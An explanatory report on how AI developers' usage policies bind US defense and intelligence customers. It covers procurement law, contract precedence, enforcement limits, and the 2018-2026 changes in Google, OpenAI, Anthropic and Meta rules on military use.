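# How AI developers write and enforce usage terms for defense and intelligence customers

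## How a developer's usage terms come to bind a military customer

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to the public. Each company publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. The policy binds military and intelligence customers only if their contract incorporates it, and only as far as procurement law allows. US procurement law developed around ordinary commercial software and fits AI models unevenly.

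An analyst at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) might use Anthropic's model, Claude, on a classified network, a government computer network for secret information. A member of the public who asked Claude to summarize a batch of intercepted messages would probably break Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids surveillance of people without their consent. The analyst can make the same request because a government addendum to the policy permits analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic describes the addendum in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed when the government cut the company off from federal work.

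The word "lawfully" makes the answer depend on rules the government writes for itself: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order on intelligence collection) and the Pentagon's own directives. These bind the analyst whether or not any contract mentions them. But if the batch came from mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's terms would forbid the request even if government lawyers had found a legal basis for it. A term that bans a named use whether or not the law allows it is a fixed prohibition.

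A contract can also incorporate the government's own rules. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer who blogs as inrearkansas, reproduces language that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to in 2026. It requires any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance act, the executive order and applicable Pentagon directives. A law-referencing clause like this bans only what existing law or policy already restricts. It may give the company a contract claim over violations that otherwise only the government's own overseers could address. But the government can rewrite a directive at any time, so inrearkansas does not consider such rules a meaningful barrier to misuse.

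The software also limits the analyst, because a model can refuse a task that the usage terms permit. Anthropic's Claude Gov models therefore refuse fewer requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

### Who signs with whom

The addendum binds the analyst's agency only if an agreement with that agency includes it, and the developer is often not the one who signs that agreement.

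Direct sales are fairly new. Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2025. It was one of four such deals, each worth up to $200 million, with the others going to Google, OpenAI and xAI. A developer that sells directly can negotiate its own terms, though how freely depends on the type of contract. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) compares these types. Fully negotiated procurements leave the most room to bargain under the ordinary rules, but agencies often avoid them for AI because they are slow. Agencies can instead order from a master agreement that another part of the government has already signed. If that agreement includes the vendor's usage policy, the ordering agency generally cannot override it.

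Much of Claude's military use came through resale. According to Open's *The Claude War*, Anthropic partnered with the data-analytics contractor Palantir and with Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies, and deployment in classified environments followed. Palantir is the lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the system integrates Claude and that the military uses it to speed up target analysis.

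In an arrangement like this, the government's contract is with the prime contractor, the company that answers to the agency for the whole system. The developer's license binds the prime, which has to include the restrictions in its own agreement with the agency. If the prime weakens them, the developer's claim is against the prime. The developer generally has no claim against the agency, because the Contract Disputes Act, the 1978 statute on claims under federal contracts, provides its procedure for the party that holds the government contract. The prime also cannot safely promise the Pentagon every lawful use of a system when the license for one component forbids some of those uses. A cloud company between the developer and the prime adds its own acceptable-use policy, so a single request from the analyst may fall under the terms of two or three suppliers.

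### What procurement law does to a vendor's license

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, requires agencies to buy commercial software under the license the vendor customarily gives the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. In the March 2026 edition of the codified regulation, this rule is still FAR's *12.212 Computer software*. In the rewritten text of *FAR Overhaul*, it is 12.107, which Pentagon contracting officers have used since February 1, 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has a parallel provision, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*, under which the Pentagon accepts the public license unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs.

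Because of the exception for needs, neither text obliges an agency to buy a license that forbids what it wants to do. But neither lets an agency demand wider rights than the vendor agrees to give. The rule therefore does not let the Pentagon remove a restriction from Claude's license or let Anthropic force the Pentagon to accept one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in effect declared the department's needs in a January 2026 memorandum, which directed that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

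Some vendor terms are automatically void because they conflict with federal law. For example, a promise that the government will cover the vendor's losses is void where it would commit money Congress has not approved, even if an official has clicked "I agree." The General Services Administration, which runs many of the government-wide master agreements, adds further limits in its *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023). Its clause deletes terms that would apply state law to the federal government, and it rules out automatic renewals. It binds the agency as the user but no government employee personally, so our analyst owes the developer nothing as an individual. AI companies often revise the usage policies on their websites, but under this clause, a change after the award that alters the government's rights, such as a new prohibition, takes effect only if both sides sign it.

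None of these lists of void terms includes a ban on a particular use, so such a ban stands unless something else in the contract outranks it. FAR clause 52.212-4 sets the order of precedence. Courtney's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-21) for FAR Part 12* contains the government-wide model text, which the memorandum put into force at the Department of Homeland Security in November 2025. When documents conflict, the schedule of supplies and services comes first, followed by the clause's own paragraphs on disputes, payment and a few other matters, then other clauses in the contract, and then the addenda, where a vendor's license normally sits.

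That ranking is worse for vendors than the previous one. BSA, a software industry group, pointed out in July 2026 comments on the proposed permanent version that only one separate clause, 52.212-5, used to take precedence over a vendor's addenda. The new text gives precedence to an unspecified set of clauses. It also no longer expressly mentions software license agreements, a mention vendors had found useful with contracting officers who were reluctant to attach commercial terms at all.

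If an AI contract has an "any lawful use" clause in its body and the developer's usage policy as an addendum, the clause should take precedence. A developer that wants its prohibition to hold would do better to write it into the schedule or negotiate a different order of precedence. Changing the order is possible in principle, because *FAR Overhaul* lets the parties tailor 52.212-4 to customary commercial practice except in paragraphs that implement a statute, and the order-of-precedence paragraph does not implement one.

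### Agreements outside the regulation

None of this applies automatically to an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract, exempt from the FAR, for research, prototypes and some production. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis of how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI systems, Trope writes that the Pentagon increasingly uses these agreements for such purchases. They need not contain any clause that the FAR or the Pentagon's supplement makes mandatory, so by default there is no presumption in favor of the vendor's public license and no ranking of the contract documents.

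Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues in Lawfare that the guardrails and the dispute procedure are then whatever the parties negotiate, within the limits of federal law. A developer with bargaining power might win the right to suspend service after a breach, which an ordinary federal contract would hardly ever give it. A developer that signs without that right has no standard clause to fall back on. Tillipman concludes that nobody can judge whether a company's red lines, the uses it says it will not support, are enforceable without knowing which type of agreement applies. The OpenAI clauses quoted above illustrate the difficulty because they list uses and laws but contain no procedure for a dispute.

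### When the customer breaks the terms

A company that catches a commercial customer breaking its usage policy can usually close the account the same day, but under an ordinary federal contract it has to keep the service running. The supplier gives notice by submitting a claim to the contracting officer, the official who administers the contract for the government. That officer's decision is final unless the supplier appeals in time. Until the dispute is resolved, the standard disputes clause requires the supplier to "proceed diligently with performance," and Trope notes that stopping work would probably put the supplier in material breach. Stopping would also damage its past-performance record, which agencies consult when they award later contracts. The General Services Administration's clause also bars a supplier from revoking or suspending the government's rights on its own initiative,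 except as the contract allows.

The government can end a commercial contract at any time for its own convenience, but it must pay for the share of work done and the reasonable costs of termination. It can also terminate for cause if the supplier defaults, in most cases after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The standard text gives the supplier no matching power, though the supplier can decline the next contract. Google did this with Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon program in which its software labeled objects in drone footage. It kept working on the program despite a protest letter from more than 3,000 employees, then did not seek follow-on contracts.

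Damages are a poor remedy for this sort of breach because they compensate for loss, and a developer whose model has summarized messages that its terms didn't allow it to summarize has still received its fee. The audit provisions in the GSA clause are designed for underpayment. If a supplier's license lets it audit the agency and the audit finds a discrepancy, the supplier sends an invoice, which the agency need not pay until any dispute is over. An invoice is adequate when a department has installed more copies than it bought, but it does little about a use the developer wanted to prevent.

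An injunction, a court order to stop, would suit the developer's purpose much better, but it is hard to get. The federal government can be sued only where Congress has consented, and for contract claims Congress has consented mainly to suits for money. The same clause puts this limit in the vendor's own license by allowing a court to grant injunctive relief against the United States only where a statute explicitly provides for it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked for an injunction against its exclusion from federal business, including its designation as a supply-chain risk. It relied on constitutional and administrative-law grounds and did not ask the court to enforce its usage policy.

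### Where the model runs

Because legal remedies are this slow, much of the enforcement depends on what the developer can do without going to court, which varies with where the model runs.

In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data center operated by the developer or a cloud company, and the customer sends requests to it. The developer can keep its safeguards in place (refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring) and update them as problems appear. On a classified network, the model may be the same, but the supplier can see into the system only as far as the government allows. Anthropic told the court that its policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee the government's operations. In an edge deployment, the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. Once the device is out of contact, the developer cannot monitor or change the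 model.

A contract that doesn't address deployment can therefore give the military more than its list of permitted uses suggests. Trope examines the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programs, whose possible objectives include retraining models on new data and transferring systems to other platforms. The guidance mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages, and it links access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, with the ability to modify the model's behavior. Trope worries that a developer could supply a system solely for aerial reconnaissance and the military could later retrain it to pick targets from an autonomous drone. The Pentagon would need the developer's cooperation to do that if the service stays on the developer's servers, but it may not if it has the weights and a license to retrain them.

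### Who should set the limits

There are five positions on what should limit military use of AI. The government thinks the law should be the only limit. A White House spokesperson, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, objected to a company "dictating how the greatest and most powerful military in the world operates." Anthropic wants the contract to include fixed prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and on mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI accepts lawful use and relies on references to existing law and on safeguards it runs itself. Others want Congress to replace what Tillipman, in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls "regulation by contract." Still others, like the Google employees who protested against Maven, want companies to refuse military work.

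Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much surveillance and weapons autonomy a lawful-use clause actually permits, whether a supplier's restriction puts military operations at risk or mostly offends a customer used to deciding for itself, and whether a developer can find out if a customer on a classified network is keeping its promises. Exporters of sensitive technology and cloud companies relied on buyers' promises about use well before anyone sold a language model to an army, and their experience is relevant to whether buyers keep such promises.

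## How AI companies' published rules on military use changed, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Google has since deleted the list, and OpenAI has deleted a ban on military use. Anthropic still bans weapons work, in more detail than before, but since 2024 its policy has also allowed it to set different terms for government customers. Because the companies increasingly settle military terms in contracts, it is much harder to learn from their published policies what an army may do with a model than what the public may do.

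### Google

Google wrote its list while employees were protesting Project Maven, its drone-footage work for the Pentagon. Employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2018 to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google published the list on June 7, days after confirming it would not renew the contract, AP reported at the time.

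Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

The list of prohibited uses in Google's *AI Principles* still allowed surveillance within accepted norms, and the same post promised further work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Headlines that called it a pledge against weapons and surveillance overstated it. The list might not even have stopped Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labeling drone footage is analysis. An early copy of the principles also included a notice that the list "may evolve."

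On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list with broad commitments to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The revised *AI Principles* promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law. Google explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users and that countries were competing for leadership in it. It said democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security."

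*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes the new reference to human rights as almost meaningless. That is harsh, since Google still commits itself to international law. But Google would have broken its old list by signing a contract for a prohibited use. The new text lacks that limit, because a company that promises appropriate oversight can take on any project and then argue about what was appropriate.

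Google later agreed to put its models on classified military networks. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside, reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed." That is plainly wrong as a comparison with 2018, but it is defensible for the 2025 text. *Google AI Principles*, a record kept by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, shows no change since the site began capturing that text, and the wording was still online on October 21, 2026.

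A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company checks public-sector contracts against its principles and its acceptable-use policy. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's reporting, also describes the 2026 contract, which permits any lawful government purpose but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons where appropriate human oversight and control are missing. Google's separate *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers users of its generative AI products. It forbids inciting violence and tracking people without their consent but has no clause on weapons, and it allows Google to make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

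### OpenAI

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without an announcement. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* attributes the change to the company's wish to discuss cybersecurity tools that would protect critical infrastructure. It also lists the ban on weapons development among the deletions, but OpenAI's written policy still prohibited developing or using weapons. The edit opened up military work such as logistics and cyber defense.

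By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the ban with a requirement for permission. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on October 3 forbids national security or intelligence use "without our review and approval." ConductAtlas' *Usage policies* records the same requirement in the version that took effect on October 29. That version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), also forbids customers to automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review. OpenAI (2026) called this prohibition long-standing in a statement included in a June 2026 Amnesty International document.

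The weapons clause covers "weapons development, procurement, or use," including conventional weapons. ConductAtlas recorded it on July 9, 2026, one day after OpenAI published national security principles that are difficult to reconcile with the clause.

In those principles, OpenAI declines to rule out intelligence operations or offensive military operations, and says targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed." It will not support systems that select and engage targets autonomously "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters." People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on the system, but they need not approve each action.

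Suppose a commander releases a drone to attack any armored vehicle within a ten-kilometer square over the next two hours, and software picks the vehicles. The July principles might permit this after what OpenAI calls heightened scrutiny. But the red lines OpenAI announced in February 2026, with its agreement to supply classified networks, included "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Read literally, that forbids this use. OpenAI maintains in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the February restrictions and the July principles are consistent. They could be if "direct" has a narrower meaning than it seems to, but OpenAI does not give one in that document.

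OpenAI attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, in safeguards and in the threats democracies face. It consulted employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process. It expects individual decisions to form a body of "case law" that will clarify the principles, and it promises to share those precedents within the company as far as legal and security obligations allow. It does not promise to share them with the public, so outsiders may be unable to see how the principles are applied.

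### Anthropic

Anthropic kept its prohibitions and made exceptions by contract. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (September 2023) had no exception for governments. It forbade anyone to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" and forbade businesses to use the models for covert tracking or battlefield management.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, 2024, lets the company sign contracts with government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first such exceptions, which Anthropic justified by saying that governments have needs and legal powers that ordinary customers lack. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence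 campaigns or warning of military activity while diplomacy might still prevent it. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a middle level on Anthropic's own risk scale, so a more dangerous model would need a new decision.

The 2024 revision also removed "utilize" from the general weapons ban's list of forbidden acts, which now read "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute." A customer could have read that as permission to use Claude to operate a weapon, although Anthropic's announcement said the design or use of weapons was still forbidden.

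Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025) lists strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their uses. It does not define the line between operational support and battlefield management, which Anthropic's public policy banned.

Later revisions made the public rules longer. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that Anthropic added high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to its rules by name in 2025. Anthropic also rewrote its rules on law enforcement in the same update, and said in its *Usage policy update* that the new wording did not change what was allowed.

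The current text took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now fills the gap left by the missing verb by banning software for operating weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement." It also bans arming drones. The ban on tracking people now covers analysis of data already collected, which the 2024 wording did not mention. The policy also now states that its prohibitions do not exclude any whole industry, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll. The clause on tailored government contracts is unchanged.

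Anthropic was willing to tailor some of its usage terms, but early in 2026 it refused to supply AI for classified networks without contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The published rules in late 2026

The table gives the most recent dated wording for the three developers. OpenAI and Google each have two entries because their general principles differ from their rules for users.

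| Document and date | Weapons | Surveillance | Intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Principles, online October 21, 2026 | No specific ban; general commitment to human oversight and international law | No specific ban | No specific rule |
| Google, generative AI policy, December 17, 2024 | No specific ban; bans content that facilitates violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No specific rule |
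| OpenAI, usage policies, October 29, 2025; weapons clause recorded July 9, 2026 | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans monitoring or profiling that compromises privacy (copy of October 3, 2025) | Requires OpenAI's review and approval |
| OpenAI, national security principles, July 8, 2026 | Permits some targeting work; bars use of force without appropriate human judgment | Bars mass domestic surveillance | Not excluded as a category |
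| Anthropic, usage policy, November 12, 2026 | Bans development and operation, including targeting | Bans tracking without consent, and battlefield management | No general permission; government contracts may add one |

Anthropic has the strictest public rules in the table but also claims the widest discretion to depart from them. The 2024 exceptions were narrow, and the company described them publicly. But the clause that allows them doesn't list any uses that a contract can never permit, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment about the next exception or wait for the company to disclose it.

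### Models that anyone can download

A developer that hosts its own model can at least close an account. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even that.

Anyone can download Meta's Llama, the best-known American open model, under a license whose acceptable-use policy forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that it would nonetheless make Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It argued that the United States and its allies would be better off if American open models rather than Chinese ones became the world's standard.

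Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese People's Liberation Army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. They took a model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on their own data to process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized and violated its policy, but it could do little else.

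Meta has difficulty enforcing its license mostly for technical reasons. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where Meta cannot see prompts, suspend an account or install new safeguards. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals Meta trained into the model. Meta can still sue for breach of the license, but only if it learns of the breach. ChatBIT became public because the researchers who built it published a paper. Even when Meta knows of a breach, a suit against a foreign army is unlikely to succeed.

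Enforcing its terms against a friendly government would not be much easier for Meta. If an American agency went beyond what Meta had agreed to, Meta, like any supplier of the US government, would be more likely to get money damages than an order stopping the agency, and it would have trouble showing a loss on a model it gives away.

The French developer Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use the software for any purpose. The difference between this license and Llama's, which restricts military use, matters to a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, such as Lockheed Martin, which might well have avoided Llama without Meta's permission. It makes little practical difference to a military that is prepared to ignore the license.

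### The July 2025 agreements

By the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all changed their published rules to allow some defense work. In July they and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

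The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that were released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making, and "warfighting."

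The agreements cover information sharing as well as software. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use.

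All four companies also agreed to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which they predict what might go wrong with future models. The stated aim is to protect the Pentagon from strategic surprise. Their engineers and policy experts are also to join military staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf finds that their forecasts offer little evidence and favor risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The conflict is real, but the Pentagon should still ask developers about their next models because they know the most about them. Someone independent needs to check the answers, and the exercises The Intercept describes do not provide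 for that.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later, because they envisage refining the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems." The phrase is somewhat weaker evidence than she suggests, since an autonomous system may be an unarmed supply vehicle. But it does show that the companies had accepted working with the military on autonomous systems at least half a year before they argued in public about autonomous weapons.

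The redactions cover the parts of the contracts that would be most useful to compare with the companies' policies. Later amendments added new deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement has a section headed "System Oversight," which is fully redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract, which may contain one.

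xAI launched its government business on the day of the award, announcing Grok for Government, a version of its product line for US agencies. The announcement came shortly after an update had led its chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, xAI also put its products on the General Services Administration's schedule, from which any federal agency can order.

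Microsoft and Amazon already hosted other companies' models for this market. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models had approval for the highest level of classified work, and Amazon had offered Claude to intelligence agencies since 2024. Both then made their own agreements for AI on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's announcement of May 1, 2026 named eight companies. Besides Microsoft and Amazon, 王 lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, but not Anthropic.

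### Why the rules changed

Critics tend to attribute these changes to money. The Intercept points to a Pentagon budget of nearly a trillion dollars, and the timing fits for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic announced its exceptions for intelligence agencies in the same post as its launch on Amazon's marketplace for those agencies. Google dropped its list of applications it would not pursue five months before its July 2025 award. The connection is weaker for OpenAI, which removed its military ban about seventeen months before its first direct Pentagon award, in June 2025. Revenue also doesn't explain why Anthropic later gave up a contract, and risked its other federal business, to keep two prohibitions.

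Google and OpenAI stress competition with authoritarian states, of which China is the most important rival. This argument is strongest for Meta's rule change. Chinese military researchers were already using Llama in breach of its license, so Meta's ban on military use mainly held back American agencies and contractors, who would have obeyed it. The argument is weaker for Google's decision to withdraw its surveillance pledge. Google had promised only to avoid surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and withdrawing that promise was odd for a company that argued democracies should lead on the strength of their values.

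Perhaps the companies' leaders simply changed their minds about defense. OpenAI describes its own shift in roughly these terms, and its leaders may well mean it. Employees' views are harder to gauge. In 2018, a staff protest over Project Maven was enough to make Google adopt a weapons ban. In October 2026, the BBC found researchers who had left Google DeepMind over its military contracts or were about to, but Google defended its review process and kept the contracts. Andreas Kirsch, one of those who left, said that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. The resignations show that many employees still hold roughly the 2018 view, though they have less influence over management than the Maven protesters had.

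Government pressure came too late to explain most of the published changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revised their rules in 2024 and Google in February 2025, while Hegseth's memorandum on lawful use dates from January 2026. Before the memorandum, Anthropic's limits on surveillance had already frustrated law enforcement agencies and annoyed the administration, according to a report relayed in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. Anthropic kept those limits, and its public policy is stricter now than it was before the dispute.

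The companies probably first loosened their rules on military use on their own, for both commercial and political reasons, and the government then pressed them to go further. That pressure mattered most in the 2026 negotiations over classified networks, where the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and could turn to another supplier if one refused.

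## The case for letting the law be the only limit

The Pentagon argues that a supplier is free not to sell to the military, but should not sell it a model and then decide which lawful operations the model may serve. The argument rests on accountability for the use of force. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and an officer who breaks those laws can face a court-martial, whereas nobody elects a software company's executives.

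Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took this position in the talks with Anthropic, and said afterwards that the military could not leave its rules and policies in one company's hands. People who distrust this Pentagon can evidently accept much of that principle. Toh and Mullins (2026) quote his remark in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* while criticizing the Pentagon's reliance on technology companies, and they too think Silicon Valley has an outsized role in how the country fights. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, another critic of the military contracts, told The Intercept in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that private corporations were making wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations," including decisions about the guardrails on a state's military.

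Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech on January 12, 2026, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes the speech, in which Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, had justified the July 2025 agreements by the need to meet "21st-century threats" with 21st-century technology. If the threats are as serious as Parnell suggests, each use that a supplier forbids may weaken the country's defenses.

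Michael's main examples are emergencies. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) reprints a podcast interview in which he describes finding 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts, including a ban on battlefield management. He says he put two cases to Anthropic. In the first, drones attack a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI picks out the decoys and aims a laser at the rest. He says Anthropic's negotiators thought they could work on that. In the second, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond, and he says they told him to call them. Michael adds that Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people were in the room.

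CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served with the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms to "national caveats," the limits governments put on the troops they sent to Afghanistan. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, but planners could send only 100 of them into combat. A commander would have a similar problem if each software supplier prohibited different uses.

The comparison explains why officers resent such terms, but planners knew the caveats in advance and worked around them, whereas the missile story involves a term that nobody had made clear. Nobody connects a language model to missile defenses in the two minutes before impact, so the two sides could settle the exception while engineers were building and testing the system. Michael still has a good reply, which is that no list of exceptions written in peacetime will cover every emergency. Permission for every lawful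 use covers the emergencies that nobody thought of.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth had already turned the argument into policy on January 9, in a Department of War (2026) memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

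He then ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services within 180 days, by July 8, 2026. He also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring the department's existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

These orders bind officials, but they bind a supplier only when it signs a contract containing the language, which Hegseth did not draft. The memorandum therefore leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful, whether the permission changes if the law later does, and whether a supplier breaches its contract if its model refuses a lawful request. In February, Lee and colleagues noted that the Pentagon had not yet released its wording. They understood the policy to mean that no usage limits should apply beyond those in statute.

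Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A department in such a hurry has little patience for negotiating each supplier's exceptions.

### How the standard spread

Google's agreement for classified work has the most detailed terms reported so far. The Information published them in April 2026. Reuters said in a story in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. But a Google spokesperson told The Information that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract.

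The government may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose," and Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes the sentence on restrictions, in which the parties say the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control."

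The permission and the duty to adjust the filters are binding, but the sentence on restrictions is much weaker. "Not intended for" only describes the parties' intent, and the sentence uses "should not" where a contractual prohibition would normally use "shall not" or "may not." Because the condition about human oversight comes at the end, it can be read as applying to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable person supervises it.

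Under another term, Google has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about operations. Google's permission would still not cover an unlawful operation, but Google would have to find out about it and then persuade someone other than the customer that it was unlawful. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Judging by the reported wording, he is close to right, although a court might use the restrictions to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the contract.

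The Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies on May 1, and Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use," while Oracle (2026) wrote "lawful use" in its own release. These press releases do not reproduce the contracts. They show how the Pentagon wanted the agreements to be understood, but they are not evidence that all eight companies signed the same clause or gave up the same control over their safeguards.

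The new agreements also weaken one part of the Pentagon's case. Michael recalls that during the dispute with Anthropic, the department depended on a single vendor and needed time to bring in others. When Google signed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding such dependence a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A sole supplier's prohibition works almost like a veto, but it is mostly an inconvenience if seven other companies have models good enough to do the job. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

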